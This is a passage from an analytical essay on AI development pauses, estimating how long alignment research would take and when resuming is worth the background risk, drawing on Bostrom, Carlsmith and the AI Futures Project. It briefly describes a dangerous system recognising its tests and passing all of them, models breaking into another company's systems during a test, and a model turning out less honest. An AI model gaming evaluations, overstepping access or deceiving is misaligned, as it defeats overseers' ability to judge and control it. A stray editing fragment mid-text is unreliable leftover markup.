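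A simpler method is for the team's reviewers to choose 80 of the month's 640 results at random and check those thoroughly. If they found no serious flaw, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3.7% of the results, or about 24 of the 640, were flawed. That is good enough for routine experiments where each error does little damage, but a safety case might depend on one of the flawed results. Reviewers should therefore check every result that a safety case depends on and sample the rest.

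Formal proofs reduce the work of human review more reliably, because software checks the proof and people only have to judge whether the definitions and theorem describe the real system. But most alignment research doesn't consist of formal proofs, and Carlsmith regards formal methods as less central to it than experiments.

None of these remedies removes the need to judge the evidence as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety case can fail even if every result in it is correct. Fifty studies may all support the same conclusion because they rely on the same doubtful assumption. A reviewer who reads one study at a time won't notice this, and a larger body of research makes it harder to see. Handing the final judgement to AI would shorten the queue, but people would first need good reason to trust it with this kind of judgement.

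### Which limit applies to which work?

The tightest limit depends on how researchers get their results and who can check them.

| Kind of work | Likely tightest limit | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known failures that a program can score | Compute, though each experiment needs little | Chips from capability research |
| Comparing ways of pretraining large models | Compute for the number of runs, time for each run | More chips and an early start |
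| Watching how a system behaves over months | Time | Short tests that reliably predict the long ones |
| Interpreting experiments | Human review | AI reviewers tested on planted errors |
| Formal theory | Human review of the definitions | Short, clear theorem statements |
| Conceptual work and the overall safety case | Human review | More experts and fewer results to check |

More experts would help with the last row, but Carlsmith describes alignment as a young field with few people who can give expert feedback, and training new ones takes years. In the meantime, developers can reduce the number of results that people have to check. At 20 results a week, the reviewers in the example could check a safety case that depends on 500 results in about six months, but one that depends on 5,000 would take them nearly five years. Developers should therefore ask their AI researchers for the shortest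 argument that would justify resuming, and judge them by its quality instead of by how many papers they produce.

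## How long would the alignment work take?

Estimates of how long the alignment work would take range from a year or two to several decades. They are judgements rather than calculations, and they differ mainly because people disagree about how hard alignment is and how much AI systems can help with it.

### From a year or two to a decade

The shortest well-known estimate comes from the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.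 Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He would use the time to improve operations and work on alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei expects that year or two to greatly reduce risk, which is less than a finished solution. He is also describing a slowdown, in which developers keep training more capable models, so the year or two would be added to the time development would take anyway.

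` text's absence of one, so none is used.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets a more demanding target, saying that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that developers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the research.

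Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox some reasons to expect the work to take more than a year. He thinks developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different architecture. Four halts of nine months each would add three years. Developers may also face a safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance they accept to build a system more safely. He compares it to the price of seat belts and airbags. If a safer method needs more compute, the training run may take longer.

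Plan A allows about a decade. Its co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will do most of the research once people have made them trustworthy enough. Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

The AI Futures Project's fallback plans allow less time. Under Plan B, the United States fails to reach a deal with China and develops AI as slowly as it can without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. Plan C relies on a responsible company with a much shorter lead, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* sets out what that company should work on. Plan D has no slowdown. The time available in these plans depends on how far behind rivals are, so it can't be used to estimate how long alignment takes. People also disagree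 about what counts as long. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives more than four months as an example of a long coordinated pause.

The delays Anthropic has adopted so far would add much less time than any of these estimates. Lifland modelled the company's 14-day wait before using new models in AI research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the transition to much more capable AI, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar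 work by three and a half to five months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, less than three months.

### Proposals that would take decades

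In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member of Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, prefers a longer delay. He would either aim for more than 25 years under Plan S, the near-complete shutdown, or let algorithms keep improving but slow them with heavy restrictions on chips. He thinks the restrictions alone would often provide 15 to 30 years. Another commenter would dismantle the chip supply chain and perhaps wait a century, in the hope that the great powers will be on much friendlier terms by then. Nobody in the discussion claims that the alignment research itself would take a century.

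Enhancing human intelligence first, the route that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, would also take decades. Its advocates expect more intelligent people to see solutions that today's researchers can't, or to find better ways of delaying superintelligence. The main options are editing embryos' genes and enhancing adults.

A commenter called kman, who co-wrote a proposal for editing genes in adult brains, now considers it "very overly optimistic", because it would need big breakthroughs in editing genes and in delivering the edits to the brain. He thinks editing the human germline, which changes the genes that children are born with, is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. If it works in 10 to 20 years and the children need 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, the first of them could start work on alignment in 35 to 45 years. More capable AI could shorten the search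 for a technique, but not the time the children need to grow up.

Enhancing most of the population would take longer still. One of the scenario's authors thinks that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations (45 IQ points) would take at least about 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and probably more than 60. He also doubts that it would help as much as its advocates expect, because many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are already highly intelligent and enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner. The advocate he was answering thinks most enhanced people would want to stop anyone who tried.

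That advocate also believes people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If he is right, a decade of work by AI systems that think like today's researchers may not be enough. A commenter with similar views adds that computing power is practically useless for the kind of theoretical research he trusts, and will probably remain so for decades. Someone who believes this has little reason to build more capable AI as a research tool.

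The AI Futures Project describes the choice between its own plans similarly. According to *Executive summary*, which quotes the scenario, people should prefer Plan S to the extent that they expect a deal with China to be stable and think scaling to more capable AIs early on wouldn't help much with safety.

| Proposal | Time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slowdown | An extra year or two | Developers can learn a great deal from current models, and a large reduction in risk is enough |
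| Plan A | About a decade | AIs at the level of top experts can become trustworthy and then do most of the research |
| Chip restrictions | 15 to 30 years | Scarce chips slow algorithmic progress substantially |
| Plan S | More than 25 years | The agreement lasts, and more capable AI helps little with safety |
| Enhancing embryos | 35 to 45 years before the research starts | Present researchers can't solve alignment, even with AI |

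### Years are a poor measure of progress

Two holds of equal length can produce very different amounts of alignment research. One of Plan A's authors therefore argues that the length of a hold matters less than how much relevant safety work gets done and how large a safety tax developers can bear.

Suppose a ten-year hold begins when AI systems make alignment research five times as fast as people working alone. It produces as much progress as those people would make in 50 years. A second hold starts at the same speed and lasts only five years, but after the first year its developers safely move to systems that make the research 100 times as fast. It produces 405 years' worth. These figures are made up, and the calculation leaves out experiments that nobody can speed up. It also assumes that the more capable systems do honest work.

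Alignment researchers also have to study the right kind of system. If developers had stopped before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers might have spent years learning how to align systems that nobody uses any more. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023. The objection is weaker for theoretical work, which may apply to more than one design.

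A hold lets developers accept a higher safety tax because their competitors bear it too. For example, governments could ban designs in which a model reasons in internal signals that people can't read, then let developers use extra compute to reach the same capability with readable reasoning. If the readable design needed three times the compute, developers would wait about 11 months for the additional chips, at the 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with rivals three months behind could hardly accept that delay alone.

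The same author roughly estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that caps compute without exempting safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. On these figures, how well people use the ten years matters more than whether they get them. These are personal guesses, and his colleague Kokotajlo, who is less hopeful, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A.

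### An example with 500 years of work

The same author guesses that avoiding the worst outcomes might take as much progress as human researchers would make in hundreds or even thousands of calendar years. That is much more than the same number of person-years, since a field of 500 people completes 500 person-years of work every calendar year.

If the work needs *H* years at human speed, nobody can speed up a share *f* of it, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the elapsed time:

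*T* = *H* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

If alignment would take 500 years of work and AI could speed up all but 1% of it a hundredfold, that 1% would take 5 years and the rest 4.95, for a total of about 10 years. The total would be about 5.5 years if 0.1% of the work could not be accelerated, and about 30 years if 5% could not.

| Work at human speed | 0.1% cannot be accelerated | 1% cannot | 5% cannot |
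|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | 12 years |
| 500 years | 5.5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 2,000 years | 22 years | 40 years | 119 years |

All these inputs are speculative. Nobody has measured how much work alignment needs, and 500 years is a convenient figure from the range one person guessed. The hundredfold speed-up is far larger than any measured so far. If alignment research sped up only 1.9 times, as METR estimated for the progress of Anthropic's models, 500 years of work would take more than 260 years.

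The speed-up would also be gradual. Suppose AI makes the research ten times as fast for the first three years, while people are still making the systems trustworthy, and 100 times as fast afterwards. If 1% of the work can't be sped up, the total rises from about 10 years to between 12 and 13.

The fixed part, the time spent waiting, may be easier to estimate directly than as a percentage. Suppose developers expect four halts, and each requires three months of training, six months of watching how the system behaves and three months of human review. That comes to 4 years. The remaining 496 years of work take about 5 years at 100 times human speed, for a total of 9. Plan A's decade is therefore consistent with a hundredfold speed-up and a few long tests, though many other combinations would also fit.

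By the same formula, if one year out of two goes to tests that nobody can speed up, the other year, at 100 times human speed, covers 100 years of work. Two years would then be enough only if alignment takes no more than about 101 years at human speed. Amodei could believe that, or he could think that the early part of the work removes most of the danger.

In Kokotajlo's more optimistic scenario, a billion aligned AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people solve the problem in a few years. This also implies a limit on how long a single line of thought can run. In three years, each AI could follow one for the equivalent of 300 human years, and adding more copies would not extend that.

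### What measurements would narrow the range?

A hold would give researchers time to measure the inputs to this estimate, including how much AI speeds up alignment work. They could give similar alignment problems to teams with and without AI help, then count the results that pass independent checks. Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are less reliable, since Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than METR found in the company's overall progress.

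Teams could estimate the fixed share of the work by recording how much of each project was spent on waits that neither more chips nor faster thinking would have shortened. They would need to follow entire projects, including the human review, because a short experiment would not capture the delay from a year-long test.

These measurements would help, but the amount of work is the larger uncertainty. In the 500-year example with 1% fixed, either doubling the speed-up or halving the fixed share cuts the total from 10 years to about 7.5. Increasing the amount of work from 200 to 2,000 years raises the total from 4 years to 40.

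Researchers could get some idea of how much work alignment will take by testing how well solutions carry over from one model generation to the next. They could align an older model, apply the same methods to a newer existing model, and count the serious failures that remain. If most methods carry over, later generations should need less work. If researchers have to start again each time, they should multiply their estimate for one generation by the number of generations still to come.

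They could also publish dated forecasts of their own milestones before starting. Plan A, for example, predicts reliable lie detectors for AIs in 2037. If the first few milestones each took twice as long as predicted, a regulator would have good reason to double the estimate for the rest. Reaching the first milestones early would be weaker evidence that the whole project will finish early, because researchers usually solve the easier problems first and the forecasts leave out problems that nobody has noticed yet.

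## When does waiting longer cost more than it saves?

It can be right to end a hold before researchers finish the alignment work, because background risk continues while they work. Waiting longer does more harm than good once another year adds more background risk than the AI risk it removes. In the example below, that happens after 3 to 12 years, depending mainly on whether the calculation counts deaths among people alive today or only threats to civilisation as a whole.

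### The stopping rule

Suppose developers go straight to superintelligence when a hold ends. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance of an AI catastrophe if they resume after *t* years, and let *m* be the yearly background risk. For things to go well, the world has to survive the wait, with probability e^(−*mt*), and then survive the resumption, with probability 1 − *P*(*t*). The chance of both is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

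The best time to resume is when *S* is highest. Setting its derivative to zero gives

−*P*′(*t*) / (1 − *P*(*t*)) = *m*.

Here −*P*′(*t*) is the speed at which research is reducing the AI risk. Waiting helps while the left side is larger than *m* and does harm once it is smaller. This is close to Carlsmith's comparison of a year's fall in AI risk with a year's background risk, except that we divide by 1 − *P*(*t*) because a pandemic during the hold destroys a good future only if resuming would have gone well. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80%, resuming has only a 20% chance of going well, so research has to reduce the AI risk by only 0.02 percentage points a year to offset a background risk of 0.1% a year.

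A minimal model that Binder published in 2021 gives a rule for how long to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk.

For an example, let the AI risk start at 20% and halve every two years. The best time to resume is then

*t*\* = (1/*k*) × ln(0.2 × (*m* + *k*)/*m*), with *k* = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347.

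| Yearly background risk | Best time to resume | AI risk at that point | Chance that things go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.2 years | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| 0.75% | 6.5 years | 2.1% | 93.2% |
| 2.5% | 3.1 years | 6.7% | 86.2% |

Resuming immediately would give an 80% chance in every row. The lowest background risk, 0.1%, is Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophes. The other two, Carlsmith's 0.75% and Bostrom's 2.5%, are estimates of an average person's yearly chance of dying. At 0.1%, the first year of waiting reduces AI risk by 5.9 percentage points, while the thirteenth reduces it by about 0.09 points, slightly less than the background risk it adds.

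The harm from bad timing also depends on *m*. When *m* is 0.1%, resuming four years too early or eight years too late lowers the chance of a good outcome by about half a percentage point, so someone unsure of the right date should lean towards waiting. When *m* is 2.5%, there is much less room for delay, and waiting longer than about eight and a half years is worse than not waiting at all.

Doubling the initial risk to 40% adds only two years to each wait, because researchers need two years to halve the risk. The speed of research matters much more, as the next table shows for an initial risk of 20%.

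| Yearly background risk | AI risk halves every 6 months | Every 2 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1 years | 12.2 years | 38 years |
| 0.75% | 2.6 years | 6.5 years | 10 years |
| 2.5% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | Resume now |

Slow progress therefore lengthens the best wait for people worried about civilisation, but can reduce it to zero for people worried about their own deaths. Two regulators with these different concerns could agree on every fact about alignment research and still differ by 38 years on when to resume.

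All these figures depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that everyone knows *P*(*t*), that it falls smoothly, and that *m* stays constant until success removes it entirely. They also depend on developers making one irreversible decision, whereas a real hold might end with approval for only the next level of capability. The hold is also assumed to work perfectly and do no damage of its own. If enforcing it added 0.2% a year to the risk of catastrophe, perhaps through war or a seizure of power, the longest wait in the first table would fall from about 12 years to 9.

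### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

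(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or *x* is below 97.1%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33.3%.

The 97.1% threshold is not a recommendation to accept such a risk, because waiting may be better than either option. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that reduces the risk each year by a fixed share of what remains. If *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, life expectancy is highest at

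*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)).

If *m*₁ is zero, this is the same stopping rule as before. Some of his results, which assume a 2.5% death rate before launch, are below.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
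| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense here only if the initial risk is high and research progresses at a moderate speed. A short wait is enough if research moves faster, while slower research reduces the risk too little to justify the years people lose by waiting.

Bostrom then varies the model's assumptions about what people value, which can shift the best launch date by decades. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. Adding moderate risk aversion makes the best wait 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

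In his more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. He deliberately avoids defining AGI precisely, but it is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work. Until it exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess at its design. Afterwards, they can run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress is fast at first, then slows because the easiest problems are solved first.

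In one scenario, AGI is available now and the stages are those below. The last column shows how an initial risk of 20% would change.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiments on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Fundamental research | No end | 2% | Falls slowly |

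The best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. These are exactly the times when one stage ends and the next begins, so the pause lengths depend mostly on how long Bostrom assumes each stage lasts. If the period of fast progress lasted four years instead of one, many of the pauses would be longer.

When developers can also choose how fast they reach AGI, hurrying is often best because it brings them sooner to the stages when research is productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This is an argument against starting a hold too early, when the available systems may be too unlike the dangerous ones for research on them to carry over.

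It also assumes that developers can build and study the real system without much danger. That was not entirely true in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. If the initial risk is 20%, doubling the death rate during the pause cuts the wait from 1.3 years to about 7 months. But if AGI itself is the source of the danger, it may be better to pause before building it.

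Medical progress, by contrast, lengthens the best pause. If treatments developed without AGI cut the death rate during the pause to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% would rise from 6.3 years to 18. It would rise to nearly 34 years if people also discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Using existing AI systems to improve medicine during a hold could therefore make a longer hold worthwhile.

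### A policy that responds to tests

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the initial risk. In Bostrom's last model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, and tests help the decision-maker work out which. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time.

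With the stages in the table, the first test comes after about two months. The average risk by then is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The decision-maker plans in advance for every possible sequence of results, and launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

Without tests, the best plan in this scenario is to wait 3.9 years whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk is 1%, 2.7 years if it is 20%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Across all seven possible levels of initial risk, tests raise the average wait to just over 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, with faster progress in the third stage, tests shorten the average wait by two years and slightly raise the average risk at launch. The outcome is still better overall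 because people get the benefits sooner.

Bostrom concludes that we should look for the best policy for responding to evidence, rather than the best launch date. This supports exit criteria over sunset clauses, although the benefit in his model is small, at most 3.6% in expected value. The tests he models are deliberately weak, so they can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

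Real tests could be less informative than the model assumes. In the model, a dangerous system has a new chance of failing each test, so repeated passes are evidence that it is safe. But a dangerous system that recognises all its tests could pass every one, and a policy that shortens the hold after passes would then bring the catastrophe forward. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results, and Soares doubts they would be.

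### Carlsmith's case for several years

Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to defend a longer delay, since he expects research to reduce the risk faster than his break-even rate of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year for some years. In the example where research halves a 20% risk every two years, the risk falls by more than 0.75 points a year for about six years and by more than 0.1 points a year for about twelve.

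The early years of a hold should be the most productive because researchers will solve the easiest problems first. The risk may keep falling by more than 0.1 points a year for some time after that. Carlsmith therefore expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would restrain the development of superintelligence for several years, especially if people cared about future generations. He assumes an ideal case in which governments can start and stop a hold rationally and without harmful side effects.

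His estimate of the harm from waiting could be too high or too low. During a hold, existing AI tools might make pandemics less likely or improve medicine, which would reduce that harm. They might also help more people build biological weapons, which would increase it. The weapons risk is his biggest doubt about a long delay, though he guesses that the early gains in alignment would still outweigh it.

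Waiting would also do less harm if superintelligence removed only part of the background risk. In Bostrom's formula, the best wait in the example rises from about 12 years to 14 if superintelligence lowers the civilisational risk from 0.1% to 0.05% instead of to zero.

### Is 2.5% too high?

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is significantly too high, though he has not fully worked out why their estimates differ. Bostrom gets an annual rate of 2.5% from an average of 40 remaining years of life by assuming that people face the same risk every year. But 2.5% of 8 billion people is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people are young or middle-aged, and most of their risk is decades away.

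The assumed death rate matters most for short pauses. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8 months if the annual death rate is 2.5%, and more than 11 years if it is 0.75%. The second figure overcorrects, because a constant 0.75% would mean that people live another 133 years on average, whereas the real death rate among people alive today rises as they age. A better model would use actual death rates by age. For a hold of a few years, though, 0.75% is much closer to the real rate, and Bostrom's tables overstate how many lives would be lost during such a hold.

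### Whose interests count?

Most of the remaining disagreement is ethical. Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. On that view, individual deaths during a hold matter far less than the survival of civilisation, so the appropriate background risk is closer to 0.1% than to 0.75% or 2.5%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

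Carlsmith calls ignoring future people here a glaring moral omission. If they are left out, a 20% chance of killing everyone counts the same as certainly killing a fifth of humanity. Both kill the same number of existing people on average, but only in the second case would there be survivors who could rebuild. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality.

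Bostrom replied there that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, nor would he endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible ethics, and prefers to work out what each part implies before combining them. He had also meant to analyse the impersonal view, but left it out to avoid lengthening the paper. Another participant defended his approach by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence.

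Even people who already exist do not all have the same interests. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch suits them better than it suits the young and healthy. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the best delay. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would make the best delay significantly longer. People may want fewer extra years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, but he assumes superintelligence would cure the illness and let friends and family live on too.

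Carlsmith and Häggström doubt that people value extra years as much as Bostrom's calculations imply. Carlsmith points out that if the calculations described what people want, people would be obsessed with living long enough to benefit from superintelligence. Few people behave this way, and he doubts that they are making a mistake. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that many people, including him, care about future generations.

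Bostrom's model of risk aversion is a partial answer. He bases the degree of risk aversion on studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. Including it lengthens most of the waits but changes the basic choice very little. In his middle estimate, the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74. This makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. The studies concerned ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how people value an extra thousand years.

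He also argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. This could be true of families, but it doesn't apply to concern for people who do not exist yet, because none of them is waiting for a cure.

**Consent.** Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. In the online discussion, another critic similarly objected that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient normally makes the final decision and can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient who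 consents to surgery risks only their own life.

Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could backfire by pushing development into secret military programmes, creating an overhang or becoming permanent. Häggström considers this disclaimer a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He also predicted that people would loosely cite the paper as a case for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

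### When progress is uneven

The stopping rule can give the wrong answer if progress stalls temporarily. Suppose the AI risk is 10% and will stay there for two years, until a long experiment finishes and its result lets researchers halve the risk. Waiting one more year would add a background risk of 0.1% without reducing the AI risk, so a regulator following the rule would resume now, with a 90% chance of a good outcome. Waiting the full two years would raise that chance to nearly 95%. A regulator should therefore compare resuming now with resuming at every later date, including dates after the stall. That requires knowing which experiments are still running, when they will finish and how much each could plausibly reduce the risk.

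In Bostrom's model, the risk can fall faster in some stages than in others, but it always falls, and the decision-maker knows the stages in advance. In practice, progress can reverse, as when GPT-6.1 Astra turned out less honest than the version before it. A change of architecture could undo several years of gains at once. Researchers may also discover a new kind of failure, which raises their estimate of the risk even though the systems are no more dangerous than before. That discovery is progress, but a regulator who looked only at the estimate would think the wait had achieved nothing.

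## What builds up during a hold, and how should scaling resume?

During a hold, unapproved projects catch up with approved developers, which is a reason to finish the alignment work sooner. Chips and unused algorithms also accumulate, which is a reason to restart slowly, because capability could jump when the hold ends.

### How fast could unapproved projects catch up?

Carlsmith's catch-up times assume that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, but estimates of that rate vary widely. If better algorithms instead divide the compute needed by *g* each year, a project with a fraction *f* of the compute that went into the best approved model draws level after

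*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *g* years.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | With 10% of the compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Every row has some support. Carlsmith's rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* and is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3-fold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds 1.6-fold when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold by tracking the models that reached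 each capability level with the least compute, but this result depends on subjective weights for the levels.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold for yearly progress, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The estimates are poor because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and a trend fitted to a handful of models can give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its data would imply an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, in a year. A regulator who plans for 3-fold progress when the true figure is 10-fold has about half as much time as expected.

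The share of compute is easy to misjudge too. It has to be measured against the approved model's training run, which uses only a small part of the world's chips. A project with 1% of all AI chips could therefore have much more than 1% of the amount of compute that run uses.

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one invention can therefore look like a series of new ones while developers keep building bigger models. If a hold stopped compute from growing, much of this apparent progress would stop as well. A covert project with few chips would also benefit less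 from the same algorithms.

This evidence comes from very small experiments, and Epoch AI notes that applying it to modern models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do, and a hold would not necessarily stop people from improving data. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In one early case, a smaller model kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The best existing systems would stay in use during a hold, so a covert project could train on their outputs. That would help the project reach the held capability level, but would help much less with exceeding it.

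Governments could also restrict research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need this, because a cap on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to lower the cap to a 27th of its original level after three years to keep the same capability out of reach, and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track them and interview them about their work. That would help much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

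### How likely is an agreement to fail?

Plan A expects inspectors to locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's calculation that a project using the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is longer than the times in the table because the project would have to go well beyond the held level, and because the agreement holds back algorithmic progress. One team member's median estimate is that a competent covert project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and a colleague thinks the figure for the United States is probably similar.

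That colleague puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement, or coming close enough to force the parties to act, at around 20%. Another author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. The authors therefore worry more about open collapse than about secret cheating. Among the precedents they have in mind, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

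These are guesses about an agreement that nobody has tried to negotiate. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario assumes the political transformation it depends on. A real agreement between less committed governments might fail sooner.

If the 50% risk is spread evenly over the ten years, an agreement has a 6.7% chance of failing in any given year. The race that follows a breakdown may be more dangerous than an orderly restart. If that race raised the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the risk of breakdown would add about 1.3 points of catastrophe risk a year. That is 13 times the 0.1% background risk to civilisation that Carlsmith uses, so leaving it out of the stopping rule would greatly overstate how long the best hold is.

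### Should safety standards fall as a hold weakens?

Carlsmith's suggestion that standards might alter as unapproved projects catch up implies that they may have to fall. Imagine that an approved developer could build the next system now with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or in a year with a 7% chance. An unapproved project would carry a 60% chance, the figure Carlsmith gives a rival in a simple example. If *q* is the chance that this project gets there during the year, waiting has a total risk of

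0.6*q* + 0.07(1 − *q*),

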